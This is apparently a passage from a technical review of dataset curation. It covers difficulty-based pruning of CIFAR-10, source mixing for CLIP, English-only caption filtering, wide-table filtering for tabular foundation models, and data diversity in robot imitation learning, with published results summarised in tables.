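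| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Keep the hardest | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Equal shares across difficulty levels | 95.2 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| Remove the hardest first | 91.5 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Equal shares after cutting the hardest | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

With half the images removed, keeping the hardest beat random selection by about two points. With 90% removed, it fell 45 points behind.

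Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to lost coverage. Easy images tend to be typical, so they lie in the crowded parts of the embedding space, as do most test images. Choosing the hardest images still keeps many easy ones if the selection is large, but may keep none if it is small. To check this, the researchers measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest selected image, which is the coverage distance C(S) with test images in place of the pool. With 30% of the images removed, the distance was almost the same for the hardest images (0.492) as for a random set (0.496). With 90% removed, it was 0.631 for the hardest images and 0.589 for a random set.

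Wrong labels add to the problem. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", a model keeps getting it "wrong". Mislabelled images therefore get high difficulty scores, and they make up a larger share of the selection as the budget shrinks.

The researchers' method, coverage-centric selection, deals with both problems.

1. Cut. Discard a fixed share of the hardest images.
2. Divide. Split the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width.
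3. Share. Divide the budget equally among the bands, starting with the band that has the fewest images. If a band can't fill its share, take all of it and pass the unused places to the others.
4. Draw. Pick images at random within each band.

Suppose three bands hold 10 hard images, 60 medium ones and 1,000 easy ones, and the budget is 100 images. The method selects 10 hard, 45 medium and 45 easy images. Keeping the 100 hardest would give 10, 60 and 30, while a random draw would give about 1, 6 and 93. The method therefore selects more hard images than a random draw and more easy ones than keeping only the hardest.

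With 90% of the images removed, the full method scored 85.7%. Its two parts scored less when used separately, with 59.4% for equal shares and 80.6% for removing the hardest images first. On ImageNet, the full method beat random selection by about five points at the same budget. The best share of hard images to discard rose from zero when half the collection was removed to 30% when 90% was removed. Finding that share takes extra training runs.

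The forgetting score also requires a full training run on the whole dataset, so pruning saves compute only if several later models are trained on the pruned data. *SubZeroCore* (2025) doesn't require training a model first. It combines coverage and density in one facility-location function and selects examples greedily. A formula sets its only hyperparameter from the size of the dataset and the share to remove.

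These results partly agree with those for language models. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, the highest-scoring web text also gave a worse model than random text, but QuaDMix beat random selection with about the top 5% of its pool. The pool and the score probably explain the difference. A web crawl contains a lot of useless text for a quality score to remove, while CIFAR-10 is a clean collection, so a difficulty score removes mostly good pictures. Selecting for difficulty also worked in *s1*, but that model had already learned the easy cases in pretraining, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers started from scratch and had no other source of them.

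### Mixing sources of images and captions

Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions from the web. They can then classify a picture without further training by choosing the label that fits it best. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million pairs each, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and LAION, which comes from Common Crawl.

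They tested the models on ImageNet and four variants of it, such as drawings of the same kinds of object. When accuracy on a variant is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, models trained on one source fall roughly on a line. A higher line means that the source is more robust, because its models lose less accuracy on the variant. The line's position hardly depends on the amount of data, so this measure separates the effect of the source from that of dataset size.

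No source gave the most robustness on every variant. Shutterstock was best on sketches, for example, and Reddit was best on objects in unusual positions and settings. Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. When the researchers mixed 7.5 million Flickr pairs with 7.5 million LAION pairs, the resulting line fell between those for 15 million pairs from each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

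A simplified mathematical model explains the pattern. Suppose that training on a source pushes a classifier in some direction, and that this direction matches the variant to degree a and ImageNet to degree b. The slope of the source's line is then a/b. Mixing n₁ pairs from one source with n₂ from another gives

slope = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂) / (n₁b₁ + n₂b₂),

which always lies between a₁/b₁ and a₂/b₂ if the b values are positive. With slopes of 2/4 and 3/4, an equal mixture has a slope of 5/8.

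This agrees with *OpenThoughts*, where equal draws from more sources usually lowered scores. But a bigger mixture can still raise accuracy on both tests, even if its line is lower. A mixture also avoids the worst result on each variant, which helps a curator who doesn't know what images the model will be used on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more from the better ones. They also found that averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each source predicts a mixture's line, without training a model on the mixture.

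### English captions and the rest of the world

Keeping only images with English captions narrows a collection by place as well as by language. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained three models similar to CLIP on each of three versions of a large web collection: pairs with English captions only, pairs with captions in all languages, and all pairs with their captions translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pairs. The table compares the English-only and translated versions.

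| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household items from 63 countries | 48.5 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| Common objects from six world regions | 91.8 | 92.8 | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3 | 54.0 | −5.3 |

ImageNet and COCO, the two benchmarks that developers report most often, favour the English filter because they consist mostly of pictures from Western countries. In the household pictures, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of items from homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% from homes with $1,998 or more. Training on translated captions reduced this 32.5-point gap to 27.4 points, mostly by improving recognition of items from poorer homes.

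A test with captions in many languages isn't enough to detect this effect. Pouget and colleagues found no significant differences on XM3600, a set of pictures with captions in 36 languages, when the captions were in English or translated into English. Tourists probably took most of its pictures from non-Western countries, and 12 of the 100 pictures from the Arab world show cars.

A curator can recover part of the loss with simple changes to the mixture or the training order. Weighting the mixture five to one towards English gave 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as English alone, and 46.4% on landmarks. Pretraining on the translated data and switching to English for the last sixth of training gave 70.3% and 45.9%. Training on English first gave 68.5% and 46.2%. The landmark test has only 1,542 pictures, so its scores have a standard error of about 1.3 points and the smaller gains are uncertain.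 The 5.6-point gain from the full translated set is much less likely to be due to chance.

The pattern also held after a separate quality filter removed about 60% of the pairs. As with FineWeb-Edu, the English filter helped on the benchmarks most similar to the data it kept.

### Tables with few columns

A tabular foundation model fills in a missing column of a table. It receives some rows with the answers included and predicts the answers for other rows, without changing its weights. During pretraining, a program repeatedly picks one column of a training table as the target and some of the others as inputs. Each choice is a separate task, so a table with k columns offers up to k × 2^(k−1) tasks, which is 5,120 for 10 columns and about 16 billion for 30.

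Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 models on a single table each and tested them on 107 others. The number of features, or columns a model can use to make predictions, was the best predictor of how well a model did, while the number of rows hardly mattered. The researchers then used a corpus of 1,732 tables to test whether only wide tables are worth keeping, and also tested deduplication and a finer kind of cleaning.

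| Training corpus | Tables | Classification accuracy | R² on numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,732 | 0.923 | 0.815 |
| Exact copies removed | 1,535 | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| At least 30 features | 607 | 0.921 | 0.789 |
| At least 30 features, copies removed | 557 | 0.920 | 0.787 |
| Poor columns removed, best version | up to 1,732 | 0.925 | 0.828 |

Keeping only wide tables lowered R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The 95% confidence intervals for the full and filtered corpora do not overlap, so this drop is clear. For classification the intervals do overlap, so the drop in performance there is less certain.

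Shaheen and colleagues explain that narrow tables contain simpler relationships and come from different fields, so removing them also removes kinds of task that wide tables lack. In a small test, adding a weak table to a strong one did no harm, with an AUC of 0.918 for the strong table alone, 0.814 for the weak one, and 0.919 for the pair. In *OpenThoughts*, by contrast, data from weaker sources displaced data from better ones. Shaheen and colleagues did not compare the 607 wide tables with 607 random ones, so part of the loss could come from having about a third as many tables.

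Deduplication made no detectable difference, although it usually helps language models. The researchers attribute this to the program choosing a new target and new rows each time, so two copies of a table seldom produce the same task. They removed only exact copies, which were 11% of the corpus, and did not test removing near-copies.

Cleaning within tables did help. The researchers dropped columns with more than half their values missing and, in other versions, dropped one of any two nearly interchangeable columns. Every version improved R² by 0.002 to 0.014. This supports using quality filters to remove small pieces of bad material, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* recommends for web text, rather than to select only the best data.

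### More rooms or more demonstrations?

Robots often learn by imitation. A person performs a task many times, by steering the robot or using a hand-held gripper, and a model called a policy learns to predict the movements from camera images. Each demonstration takes a person's time, so a team has to decide whether to record more in one place or move to another.

The largest controlled test is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. For two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, the researchers collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They trained policies on 1 to 32 of these environment-object pairs, using different fractions of the demonstrations, and tested them only in new environments with new objects.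 A program randomly picked which policy the testers ran next.

Scores kept rising with the number of pairs, but extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per pair. The researchers then recorded two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, with 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and success rates in new places were 87.5% and 90%. For the mouse task, however, they estimate that raising the score from about 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1 would need 1,191 pairs.

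Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested how the breadth of pretraining data affects robot policies. They drew three samples of the same size from a collection of one million demonstrations, pretrained a policy on each, fine-tuned all three policies on the same four tasks, and scored them from 0 to 1.

| 10% sample | Average score |
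|---|---|
| All demonstrations from a tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| All demonstrations from the tenth of tasks most like the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations from every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample gave the best results, although fewer of its demonstrations involved the tested skills (59%, against 71% for the sample of similar tasks). It beat the sample of similar tasks by 0.10, about as much as the gain from pretraining on a million varied demonstrations instead of 100,000 (0.58 against 0.47). For language models, by contrast, choosing examples close to a known task often worked best.

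These results agree more with the G-Vendi experiment than with *OpenThoughts*. The same people record each new room in the same way, so adding rooms doesn't bring in worse data, whereas adding breadth did in *OpenThoughts*.

Robot policies improve most on the factor that varied in their training data. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in new scenes by 36.5 points with the better of two training methods. With new objects, both methods did worse than the starting policy, although the better one recovered as the number of scenes increased. Varying the training objects improved success with new objects only once there were eight of them. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) held the number of demonstrations at 1,000 and increased the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000, and success in 100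 new scenes rose steadily. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on first-person video of skilled work for training robots, describes an earlier experiment in which backgrounds stopped limiting a policy once the training data covered them well, but camera position remained the hardest factor.

Diversity scores can also predict success for robots. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between a diversity measure and success rates in simulated tasks. The experiments also varied the number of demonstrations, so dataset size may explain part of the correlation.

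### Variety in how people do the task

Different operators do the same task at different speeds, and this variety can make the trained policy worse. A policy usually predicts a fixed number of upcoming movements. If one operator moves twice as fast as another along the same path, the training data pairs the same camera image with two different sets of movements. Shi and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the typical speed for each image, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53 without adding any demonstrations. They kept differences in path because they regard them as real alternative strategies.

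Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, found that variety in paths has limits as well. They shifted, rotated and rescaled each path so that only its shape counted, then computed

H = ln(d) + ln(Σ λⱼ).

The λ values measure how much the paths vary along each independent kind of difference in shape. The number d is the effective number of such kinds, calculated, like the Vendi score, as the exponential of an entropy, and the sum measures how far apart the shapes are. In simulation, a program made the robot arm approach its target through points on a circle, so the researchers could raise H by widening the circle without changing the task. Success rose with H at first and then fell. They suggest that a little variety makes a policy less brittle, but too much leaves it unable to choose between approaches, and averaging two good paths can produce a bad path.

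The best level of variety was lower when the policy had more data or an easier task. For a policy with large-scale pretraining, success fell as paths became more varied. This differs from *OpenThoughts*, where several different answers to the same question did no harm.

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) used head-mounted cameras to record people doing household tasks. With two hours of recordings from one scene, a model predicted a new person's hand movements better as the number of people recorded rose from 1 to 16. More scenes likewise improved predictions in new scenes. This does not contradict the result on operators' speeds, because the test here was to predict a new person's movements, not to control a robot. It is also weaker evidence about robots, because the researchers measured only prediction error, which *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*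 found often fails to match real performance.

In the robot trials that Punamiya and colleagues ran, eight hours of varied human recordings brought little gain by themselves, but they helped once the team added some recordings that matched the robot's own tasks and scenes.

Variety in the robots used for pretraining may matter less than developers have assumed. Shi and colleagues compared a policy pretrained on data from one type of robot with another pretrained on data from 22 types, then adapted both to a robot that the single-type policy had never used. The single-type policy averaged 0.43 on five real tasks and the 22-type policy averaged 0.38, a gap close to the margin of error. The two datasets also differ in how consistently people recorded them, so the comparison shows only that a policy can adapt to a new robot without pretraining on many types.
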